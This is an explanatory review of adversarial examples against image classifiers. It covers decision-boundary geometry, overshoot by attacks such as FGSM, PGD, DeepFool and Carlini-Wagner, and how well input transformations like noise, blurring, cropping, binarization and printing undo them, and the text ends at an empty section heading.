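# Adversarial examples near the decision boundary and defences that alter the input

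## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the idea of altering the input

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and most attempts to remove it have failed or helped only a little. One family of defences, called input transformations, alters every image before the classifier sees it. The defender may crop, compress or blur the image, add random noise to it, or run it through a denoising model. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and much-discussed version of this approach. Many adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's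 label changes, so a small alteration might move them back across it. Whether it does depends on how the attacker made the image and whether the attacker knew that the defender would alter it.

### Images as points

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Any such list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so editing an image moves its point. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A 224-by-224 photograph from ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

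A neural-network classifier takes an input point and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The label is the class with the highest probability. Because every point receives a label, the classifier divides the input space into regions, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie, and crossing it changes the label.

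Nobody can draw this boundary for a real network, but anyone who has a copy of the network can compute its gradients. A gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives how fast some output, such as a logit, changes as that pixel value increases. As a vector, the gradient points in the direction that increases the output fastest.

The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and the original. Its size can be measured by the L2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, or by the L-infinity norm, which is its largest change to any one pixel value. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Raising every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms.

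### Two forms of the attack problem

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, r for the perturbation and f for the classifier. An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Or the attacker can fix a budget ε and do as much damage as possible within it:

maximise L(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that the network was trained to reduce. It is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. Both forms also have a targeted variant, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

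Whether an attack seeks the smallest perturbation or the highest loss matters a great deal for a defence that slightly alters images. The smallest perturbation ends at the decision boundary, because going further would only make it larger. Maximising the loss gives no reason to stop there. The distance by which an adversarial example lies past the boundary is its overshoot, which varies widely among the four standard attacks.

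The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Every pixel value moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 fooled one network on 89.4% of test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Such high confidence suggests that the altered images were well inside the wrong region. The step is the same length for every image, regardless of its distance from the boundary, so the overshoot varies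 and is often large.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller sign steps, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the loss rose and then levelled off after a small number of steps. PGD does not stop when the image crosses the decision boundary. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, followed the straight line from each original image to its PGD version. They found that the true class stopped being the highest-scoring class 43% of the way along on average, so more than half of the average perturbation lay beyond the boundary.

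DeepFool belongs to the smallest-perturbation camp. If the boundary were flat, the shortest way across would be the perpendicular, which a one-line formula gives. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply that formula to a linear approximation of the network, move the image, make a new approximation at the new point, and repeat until the label changes. The procedure often converges to a point on the boundary itself, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to get across. The overshoot is therefore around 2% of the distance travelled. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's own L2 length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. (The L2 norm is a harsh measure for a method that moves every pixel value equally, so some of that gap comes from the yardstick.)

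The Carlini-Wagner attack comes with a dial for overshoot. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant times the penalty

max( highest other logit − target logit, −κ )

where κ, the confidence setting, is the lead that the target class must reach before the penalty stops falling. At κ = 0 there is nothing to gain beyond a tie, the distance term pulls the image back towards the original, and the result comes to rest against the boundary. At κ = 20 the target's logit has to lead by 20, which after softmax means odds of nearly half a billion to one over the runner-up. Carlini and Wagner had a use for such images. Between two MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the second network as well as the first rose steadily with κ and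 came close to 100% at about 20.

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 are minimum-distance attacks, while Carlini-Wagner at a large κ is a high-confidence attack. PGD sets no margin, but it leaves images on the far side of the boundary much as the high-confidence attack does.

### Two claims about nearness

Researchers often describe adversarial examples as "near the decision boundary". The phrase covers two claims, and defences that transform the input need both to be true. The first is that an ordinary image is near a boundary only in rare directions, so a small random step will almost never cross it. The second is that an adversarial image is near a boundary in many directions, so a small random step has a fair chance of moving it out of the wrong region.

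There is strong evidence that ordinary images can be vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations yet rarely be misclassified under random ones of similar size. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of those images. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, only 0.17% of the images were ever misclassified. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On a standard ImageNet network, which has far more input dimensions, only 2.5% were misclassified even at ten times the length. This fits a result reviewed in *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard,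 2017) that the gap between random and worst-case distances grows as the square root of the number of dimensions.

The evidence on adversarial images is more mixed. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the results with untouched ones. Both kinds of image lay only a few gradient steps from a decision boundary, so distance in the direction that reaches the boundary fastest could not distinguish them. However, random noise changed the network's output far more on the attacked images, as would be expected if the two kinds of image differ in how many directions lead across a boundary.

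Roth and colleagues found that their PGD images lay slightly further from the nearest boundary than the originals did, at a mean L2 distance of 0.37 against 0.27. When they moved sideways from an adversarial image, at right angles to the perturbation, the probability of the true class tended to rise. They describe the wrong region as a cone with the true class around it. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial examples fill long unbroken stretches along the attack direction rather than tiny pockets, since a region can be long in one direction and narrow in the others. If the region is a cone, an adversarial image need not be barely past the boundary for a sideways push to help. The push may still not restore the correct label, though. When Roth and colleagues added noise, the true class gained probability fastest among the classes other than the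 wrong label, but on average it never became the most probable.

### The argument for altering the input

Set out in steps, the case for the defence runs as follows.

1. The adversarial image lies barely past the boundary. For a minimum-distance attack this is true by construction. For any other attack it needs evidence, and for PGD the evidence is against it.
2. A small change moves the image back into the region of its correct class. This needs evidence for each kind of change, because the image might stay where it is or land in some third class.
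3. An ordinary image keeps its label under the same change. This also needs evidence for each kind of change. Sutton and colleagues supply it for moderate random noise, which tells us little about crops or compression.
4. So a defender who alters every input will correct the adversarial images and leave the others alone.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the effect of added noise depends on the overshoot. Suppose the boundary is flat, the original image lies at distance D from it, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3D to every pixel value. The chance that the noise carries a point across the boundary depends only on the point's distance from the boundary divided by that standard deviation. A DeepFool image with an overshoot of 0.02D returns to the original side in about 47% of draws, while the original image crosses in about 0.04%. An image with the overshoot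 of the average PGD example above, roughly 1.3D if the attack moved straight toward the boundary, returns about once in 100,000 draws.

If the boundary is flat, noise alone can restore the true class in at most half of the draws, however small the overshoot. A defence that does better must therefore benefit from a curved boundary or from a transformation that favours the true class for some other reason. The noise is also large compared with the attack. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noise of this strength has an L2 norm about 17 times D.

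The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that for minimum-distance attacks at κ = 0, meaning no added confidence margin, any further slight perturbation may undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file could weaken an attack, so they had to add a search over single-pixel changes to repair it. Rounding rarely affected the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

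### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes an unaware attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation against the undefended classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack with it in mind.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the classifier. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker may see only the output scores or only the label, or may have no contact with the classifier and build the adversarial example on a substitute network in the hope that it transfers. An attacker can have white-box access to the classifier and still not know about the defence. Yu and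 colleagues call this case "gray-box", and many of the early successes of input transformations were against attacks of this kind.

An adaptive attacker can get around a random transformation by averaging gradients over many draws of it, a standard method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, which is known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Yu and colleagues averaged over noise, and after about 100 gradient steps their adversarial images were as stable under noise as real photographs. The images had also moved away from the boundary, deep into the wrong class, which shows that an attacker can choose how far past the boundary to go.

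### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly when nobody is attacking, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. For one standard ImageNet network, Roth and colleagues measured 77.0% clean accuracy and 7.2% robust accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Some authors, including Wang and colleagues, instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong. Another measure is the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which has the advantage of not depending on a budget.

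A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack used to measure it is also reported. Attacks only approximate the worst perturbation, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack overstates robustness. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their best network against a white-box PGD attacker and more than 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other networks. An evaluation of an input transformation needs to report at least the clean accuracy with the transformation applied, since altering ordinary images can cause misclassifications, and the robust accuracy against both an attacker who doesn't know about the transformation and an adaptive attacker who does.

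## How near the boundary is in the worst direction and in random ones

Random noise rarely pushes an image across a decision boundary, even a very close one, because in thousands of dimensions nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, quantify how much farther away the boundary is in a random direction than in the worst one. This difference explains why classifications of ordinary photographs are stable under noise. It also gives a defender less reason to expect noise to restore the correct classification of an attacked image, since the same geometry applies on the other side of the boundary.

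### The square-root rule

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from an image with d pixel values, the shortest path to it is the perpendicular, of length D. A path at an angle θ to the perpendicular has length D/cos θ. For a random direction, cos θ is usually around 1/√d, because the squares of a random unit vector's d components sum to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d. The boundary is therefore about √d times farther away in a random direction than in the worst one.

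A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55, but distances to the boundary along random lines vary widely around 55D. For a single flat boundary, half of all random lines through the image meet it within 82D, and one in twenty is so nearly parallel to it that they meet only beyond 880D.

Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who receives m random directions and may use the best combination of them. These combinations form a random m-dimensional subspace. The unit vector perpendicular to the boundary has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto that subspace, so the boundary is about √(d/m) times D away within it. With m = 31, or 1% of CIFAR-10's dimensions, the multiple falls from 55 to 10. In one demonstration, they added shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph, with d/m = 228 and therefore a predicted multiple of 15. The network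 mislabelled the result, although the words were too faint to see.

Real boundaries are not flat, so the theorem for general classifiers comes with a condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. Let R be the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary, and let the curvature κ be 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary. The condition is

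κD ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ is a correction that is large for small m and approaches 1 as m grows. When the condition holds, the distance within the subspace very probably lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · D, give or take similar corrections.

This strict condition requires R to be at least 500 times D when d = 3,072 and m = 31, and at least 15,360 times D for a single random direction, before counting the correction. Fawzi and colleagues considered κ too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the adversarial direction and a random one. The boundary lines in these slices were nearly straight except where the boundaries of different classes meet, and their curvature satisfied the condition for m down to about d/1,000. This is weak evidence that the condition holds, because a random slice can easily miss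 the few directions in which a boundary bends most.

The distances themselves are better evidence. For 1,000 images per network, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation overall and then for the smallest one inside a random subspace. These are the results for LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10:

| Subspace dimension m | Share of d | Predicted multiple of D | Measured mean multiple |
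|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1/4 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 192 | 1/16 | 4 | 4.08 |
| 85 | 1/36 | 6 | 6.24 |
| 48 | 1/64 | 8 | 8.48 |
| 31 | 1/100 | 10 | 11.0 |

For two larger ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, the measured distance in subspaces of dimension d/100 was only 4% above the prediction. The measurements do not cover smaller subspaces, so they do not test the √d rule for a single direction. The measured distances are also slightly above the prediction at every subspace size, and the gap grows as the subspace shrinks. This could be because the boundary curves away from the image or because the search missed the best direction in the smaller subspaces.

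### Reading the distance off the noise

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of an image's d pixel values has a length of about σ√d. Only the component perpendicular to a flat boundary can move the image across it, and that component has standard deviation σ whatever the dimension. An image at distance D from the boundary therefore crosses it in a fraction μ = Φ(−D/σ) of draws, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At σ = D, the noise is about 55 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, and it changes the label in 16% of draws.

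Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn the relation round, so that the error rate under noise gives the distance to the boundary:

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. In CIFAR-10's dimensions, the noisy copies are about 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far. A small error rate under heavy noise therefore implies a nearby adversarial example, even if the boundary has no strange features.

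Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave this way. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the line for a flat boundary. The largest departure came from an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images), whose boundary was farther away than the formula predicts.

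The agreement can be rough for single pictures. A network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula therefore puts that class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. An attack allowed to reach any class found "indri" at 0.024. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as "frog". The formula gives a distance of 0.115 (the paper prints 0.081), and the attack succeeded at 0.159. Ford and colleagues also report an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise.

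These results also apply to input transformations, because a transformation and the network behind it together form one classifier with its own boundary. If that boundary is roughly flat, a transformation that moves it away from ordinary images should also improve accuracy under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several of these defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and random resizing with padding, and found that none improved accuracy under noise. By then, other researchers had broken all of them with stronger attacks.

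Sutton and colleagues supply a theorem for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. Past a flat boundary at distance D, the chance of a changed label is at most

½ · (1 − D²/δ²)^(d/2)

For d = 3,072 and δ = 10D, the bound is about one in ten million, so fewer than one image in a thousand should change its label in 2,000 draws. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, 41% did. The attack searched for the boundary only along a gradient direction, so it probably overstated D. A flat boundary at 0.63 of the measured distance would produce failures at about the observed rate, so the gap need not mean that the boundary is far from flat. The bound is so sensitive to D that modest errors change the prediction a thousandfold. This makes it a poor tool for judging real networks, though it explains well why noise tests miss adversarial examples.

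Sutton and colleagues also found that the effect can disappear when the typical distance from the data to the boundary shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. The chance that noise will change a label then stays well above zero in any dimension. Images from minimum-distance attacks are almost that close to the boundary, unlike ordinary images.

### Pushing an attacked image back

Suppose that an attacker has moved the image straight across a flat boundary and left it with an overshoot of s. The perturbation has length D + s. A transformation that leaves the picture itself alone and shrinks the perturbation to a fraction c of its size brings the image back when c(D + s) < D, which means

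c < D/(D + s)

With D = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the fraction is 0.98, so removing 2% of the perturbation is enough. With s = 0.5, the defender has to remove half of it. The PGD images that Roth and colleagues followed crossed the boundary 43% of the way along on average, so the defender would have to remove 57%.

Real transformations also change the original image. Blurring is linear, so the blurred adversarial image equals the blurred original plus the blurred perturbation. Suppose a blur halves a perturbation of 0.51 to 0.255, but also reduces the original's distance from the boundary from 0.5 to 0.2. The original keeps its label, but the attacked image stays on the wrong side because 0.255 is more than 0.2, even though the blur removed about 25 times as much of the perturbation as the first calculation required. The defender needs a transformation that weakens the perturbation much more than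 it weakens whatever the network uses to recognise the image.

### Noise and the majority vote

Zero-mean noise does not shrink the perturbation, and if the adversarial image is past a flat boundary, fewer than half of its noisy copies return to the correct side. With D = 0.5, the earlier figure of 47% for a DeepFool image corresponds to s = 0.01 and σ = 0.15. Stronger noise brings that figure closer to 50%, but it never gets there. At σ = 0.5 it is 49%, and 16% of noisy copies of the original image are misclassified.

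Voting over many noisy copies lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.15, the majority among 1,001 copies of the same image is correct only about 5% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever label is more likely. Noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on images with σ = 0.15 noise labelled 77.5% of equally noisy test images correctly, whereas an ordinary network reached 95% on clean ones.

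Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is very unlikely to restore an attacked image's label. This follows if the image lies several σ past the boundary, but it is too strong for an image that has barely crossed. Their own zero-margin case is a closer model of such an image, and a single draw of noise restores its label almost half the time. A vote over many draws can restore the label only if there are several boundaries or the boundary is curved.

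When several boundaries are nearby, noise can easily move most copies of an adversarial image out of the wrong region. If that region is a slab 0.05 thick with the true class on both sides, and the image sits in the middle, noise at σ = 0.15 moves 87% of copies into the true class. If the region is a right-angled corner between two flat boundaries, noise moves an image at the tip out of it in 75% of draws. But if a third class lies across the second boundary, many of those copies will receive a different wrong label.

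### Which way the boundary bends

When the boundary is curved, whether noise helps depends on which way it bends. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curvature at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two networks, LeNet and NiN. A surface in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, each describing its bend in one direction. Most were close to zero, and the rest had both signs but were skewed towards negative values, which in their convention means that the boundary bends away from the image. Where it does, the wrong class's region bulges towards the image and the correct class's region surrounds the bulge. A sideways step from the tip of the bulge therefore lands in the correct class, as a noise vote requires.

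An earlier version of the work, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), used this asymmetry to undo attacks. The same bulge has the opposite sign when seen from the adversarial image. The sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of DeepFool images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. (The table with these figures reverses the two signs given in the text, but the algorithm follows the text.) On ImageNet, the algorithm chose the class towards which the boundary curved most strongly and recovered the correct label for 92% of attacked images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Detection became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5, as one would expect, because the method relies on the shape of the boundary nearby.

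How much curvature would a noise vote need? A sideways step of length t makes a surface with curvature k fall away by about kt²/2. Noise takes such a step in all d − 1 sideways directions at once, so if k is the average amount by which the boundary bends away from the original, the boundary recedes by roughly

(d − 1) · kσ²/2

and the true class wins the vote when this exceeds the overshoot s. For d = 3,072 and σ = 0.15 the recession is about 35k. An overshoot of 0.01 then requires an average curvature of only 0.0003, equivalent to a sphere with a radius of about 3,500, or 7,000 times D. An overshoot of 0.5 requires a radius of 69. The bend can be this slight because the noise has thousands of directions in which to add up.

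This result is in some tension with the square-root theorem. A boundary that met the theorem's condition for a single random direction would have a radius of at least 15,360D, or 7,680 in this example, and would recede by at most 0.0045, less than half of the smaller overshoot. So a boundary flat enough for the theorem to guarantee that an ordinary image is stable under noise would be too flat for noise of this strength to correct the vote on an attacked one. Real networks may violate the condition and still follow the √d rule, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recession formula is also only a local approximation. Noise at σ = 0.15 has a length of 8.3, and curvature measured at one point is a poor guide to the boundary that far away.

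The boundary also bends mostly in a few directions that many images share. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and kept the leading 200, which make up 6.5% of CIFAR-10's dimensions. Noise within this subspace caused far more errors in LeNet than equally strong noise outside it. A random vector has 0.25 of its length in the subspace, while an adversarial perturbation had 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN. The change produced by slightly shifting an image had 0.22 on LeNet and 0.24 on NiN, about the same as a random vector.

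*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) suggests why the curved directions matter so much. Moving images along a direction with strong curvature towards some class raised that class's score until it overtook all others, whether the steps went forwards or backwards. Moving them along flat directions hardly changed any score. If steps either way favour the same class, zero-mean noise can favour it too.

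Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, criticise the formulas that several earlier papers used to calculate these curvatures. One of these formulas, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, includes a projection that is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Using their own formula and networks smooth enough for curvature to be well defined, Paiton and colleagues still found that boundaries near CIFAR-10 images tend to have negative average curvature after ordinary training. The direction of the bend therefore seems to be a real property of these networks.

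They also searched for the shortest way across the boundary from each of 100 images, then for the shortest way at right angles to the first, and so on through 50 directions. On an ordinarily trained network, the first direction crossed the boundary within an L2 distance of 0.25 for 98% of images, and the tenth did for 89%. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the second search would have found no crossing, because every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to the boundary. The other crossings must come from other classes' boundaries or from parts of the boundary that curve towards the image. The 50 directions are under 2% of the input's dimensions, so the boundary could still curve away from the image on average.

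The distance to the boundary grows smoothly from one direction to the next, which Paiton and colleagues take as evidence against adversarial examples sitting in sharp spikes of the boundary. The bulge seems to be broad and gently rounded. It also seems to be connected to genuine images with the same label. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, each with an adversarial image and a genuine image that shared a label, from an ImageNet network. For every pair, they found a path between the two images that appeared to stay within the region for that label. The paths were on average 0.01% longer than a straight line.

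Paiton and colleagues' measurements showed that adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and more distant. By the recession formula, noise should then be less likely to restore the correct classification of an image that does cross the boundary.

### Noise around real adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested how adversarial images respond to added noise. They used a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a deep network called OverFeat for ImageNet. For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images with an attack that searched for the smallest distortion producing a chosen wrong label. They then added noise to each image 100 times at every strength, with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the distortion. The adversarial images left the wrong class completely only when the noise was considerably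 stronger than the distortion, especially on ImageNet. The original images were much more stable at every noise strength.

Tabacof and Valle infer that adversarial images occupy large regions instead of isolated points. A flat boundary is enough to explain most of this, since everything beyond it is one large region. If the distortion has length D, noise of the same length has a σ of roughly D/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For OverFeat's 146,523 pixel values, an image that overshoots the boundary by just 1% of D is nearly 4σ past it, and fewer than one noisy copy in 10,000 would return to the original side. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the same relative overshoot is 0.28σ, and 39% would return. At higher resolutions, an attacked image therefore has to be closer to the boundary, relative to D, for noise of this strength to help.

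The results for the two MNIST classifiers fit the limit on how often noise can move an adversarial image back across a flat boundary. The linear classifier's boundaries between pairs of classes are all flat. Weak noise removed the adversarial label from more of its images than from the convolutional network's, but under the strongest noise, more of the linear classifier's images kept the wrong label.

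A single flat boundary cannot explain OverFeat's results. With noise as strong as the distortion, nearly every adversarial image either kept its wrong label in all 100 trials or lost it in all of them. Past a flat boundary, at least half of the noisy copies should have kept the wrong label, so the images that lost it every time must have been near a curved boundary or several boundaries at once. Noise with occasional large values, drawn from the distortion's own pixel values, also affected OverFeat more than Gaussian noise of the same variance. On a flat boundary the two should have nearly the same effect, because the contributions of thousands of pixels are added together. However, an image that loses the wrong label may not regain the right one, and a defender who takes a vote needs most of the copies to be classified correctly.

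## Printing, scanning and cropping as accidental defences

A bank that reads handwritten cheques by machine has to scan them first, which slightly shifts, blurs and speckles every digit. If changes that small can undo an attack, scanning is already an accidental defence. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) argued that ordinary image capture undoes nearly all attacks on text. But its main test used attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed, and experiments with real printers and cameras have given much more mixed results.

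### Imitating a scanner

Graese and colleagues printed an image, scanned it back in and estimated how this had changed it. They imitated each effect in software: a shift of one pixel to the right, a little random noise, a blur of about one pixel sideways and half a pixel vertically, and a crop from 28×28 to 27×27 pixels followed by resizing. The classifier was LeNet, trained on MNIST digits.

They used 10,000 adversarial images from each of two attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method, with ε raised only until the label changed. The other, the fast gradient value method, moves each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient instead of by a fixed amount. LeNet mislabelled every one of these images before any transformation. These are the shares it labelled correctly afterwards:

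| Change to the image | Ordinary digits | Fast gradient sign | Fast gradient value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| One-pixel shift | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Crop and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Five crops, predictions summed | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
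| Binarization | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

Most of the transformations barely raised the error rate on ordinary digits, but the one-pixel shift raised it from about 1% to 5%. Retraining LeNet on a mixture of ordinary and transformed digits removed that increase. The retrained network also labelled 57% of the untransformed fast-gradient-sign images correctly, but the attacker had computed those images against the old network, so some of that gain may have come from the images transferring badly to the new one.

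Noise did worst on the fast-gradient-sign images, at 28%, which is within the 50% limit for noise at a flat boundary. The 58% for the other attack is above that limit, so many of those images must have been near a curved boundary or several boundaries, unless clipping at black gave the noise a non-zero mean.

The shift and the crop did better, although a shift leaves the perturbation at full strength. This is probably because moving a digit by one pixel changes the values along the edge of every stroke. That change moves the image far in pixel space, to a point where the network's gradient differs from the one the attacker used.

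### Why binarization works on digits

Binarization makes every pixel fully black or fully white. Graese and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold from the image's own distribution of grey levels. Nearly all the pixel values in an MNIST digit are already close to 0 or 1. With a threshold near 0.5, a black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.2 goes back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.8 goes back to 1. Binarization therefore removes almost the whole perturbation and leaves the digit alone, so it should also work when the overshoot is large. (The attacked digits scored higher than the ordinary ones, 99.24% against 98.76%, probably because the attacker had started from digits that LeNet labelled correctly.)

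Binarization does not undo an attack that turns a few pixels completely from black to white, because no threshold reverses that change. Graese and colleagues accept that binarization alone may fail against some kinds of adversarial noise, but they expect the speckle removal in document software to remove most of it.

Pixel values in photographs span the whole range, so a threshold would discard the shading and colour that the network relies on. It could also magnify an attack. For example, raising a pixel from 0.499 by only 0.004 would change its thresholded value from 0 to 1, making the change 250 times larger. For ImageNet, Graese and colleagues instead used the four imitated scanner effects, and GoogLeNet then labelled 63% of 15,000 fast-gradient-sign images correctly. They give no figure for ordinary photographs under the same treatment, so it is unknown how much accuracy the treatment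 loses on them.

They concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They excluded attackers who can send a file straight to the classifier, for example to get past an image filter. They extended the argument to cars, whose cameras record a road sign many times. Assuming that each frame of an attacked sign has an independent 90% chance of a correct label, they put the chance of 15 errors in 30 frames at about one in a million, though their formula gives about one in six million. The independence assumption is doubtful, because all 30 frames show the same perturbation and may fail together.

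### Photographs and printouts

A very small crop can remove a photograph's adversarial label. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) altered a picture of a Labrador so that an ImageNet network labelled it "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Cropping one row of pixels reduced that confidence to 50.25%. A slightly larger crop changed the label to "golden retriever" at 56.49%, which is a dog but the wrong breed. Rotating the image by one degree restored the label "Labrador retriever", but making it 50% brighter didn't change the "tennis ball" label. This is a single picture, so it can't show how often such small changes work.

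Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured this on larger samples. They attacked ImageNet photographs, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. They did not control the lighting or prepare the images for the camera. Each setting used 102 images. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of images misclassified because of the attack that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

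The destruction rate for the fast gradient sign method was 61.1% at an ε of 2/255 but only 12.5% at 16/255. This explains much of the disagreement with Graese and colleagues. Kurakin and colleagues fixed ε in advance, so many of their images went well past the boundary.

Overshoot is only part of the explanation, because finer attacks survived less well at the same ε. At 16/255, the destruction rate was 40.4% for an attack that takes many small sign steps, and 72.2% for a version aimed at the class the network considered least likely. Kurakin and colleagues then chose only images for which the network gave its wrong label a probability of at least 80%. The destruction rate of the one-step attack fell to 5.1%, but the rates for the two iterative attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence by fitting the perturbation to exact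 pixel values, which a camera does not preserve. High confidence in the digital image therefore does not guarantee that an attack will survive, as one would expect if the region where the network gives the wrong label is long in the attack direction and narrow in the others.

Among the simpler changes made in software, adjusting brightness and contrast corrected fewer than 5% of the images from the one-step attack and the untargeted iterative one. Blur, noise and JPEG compression corrected up to 80–90% of the images from iterative attacks.

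### Moving cameras

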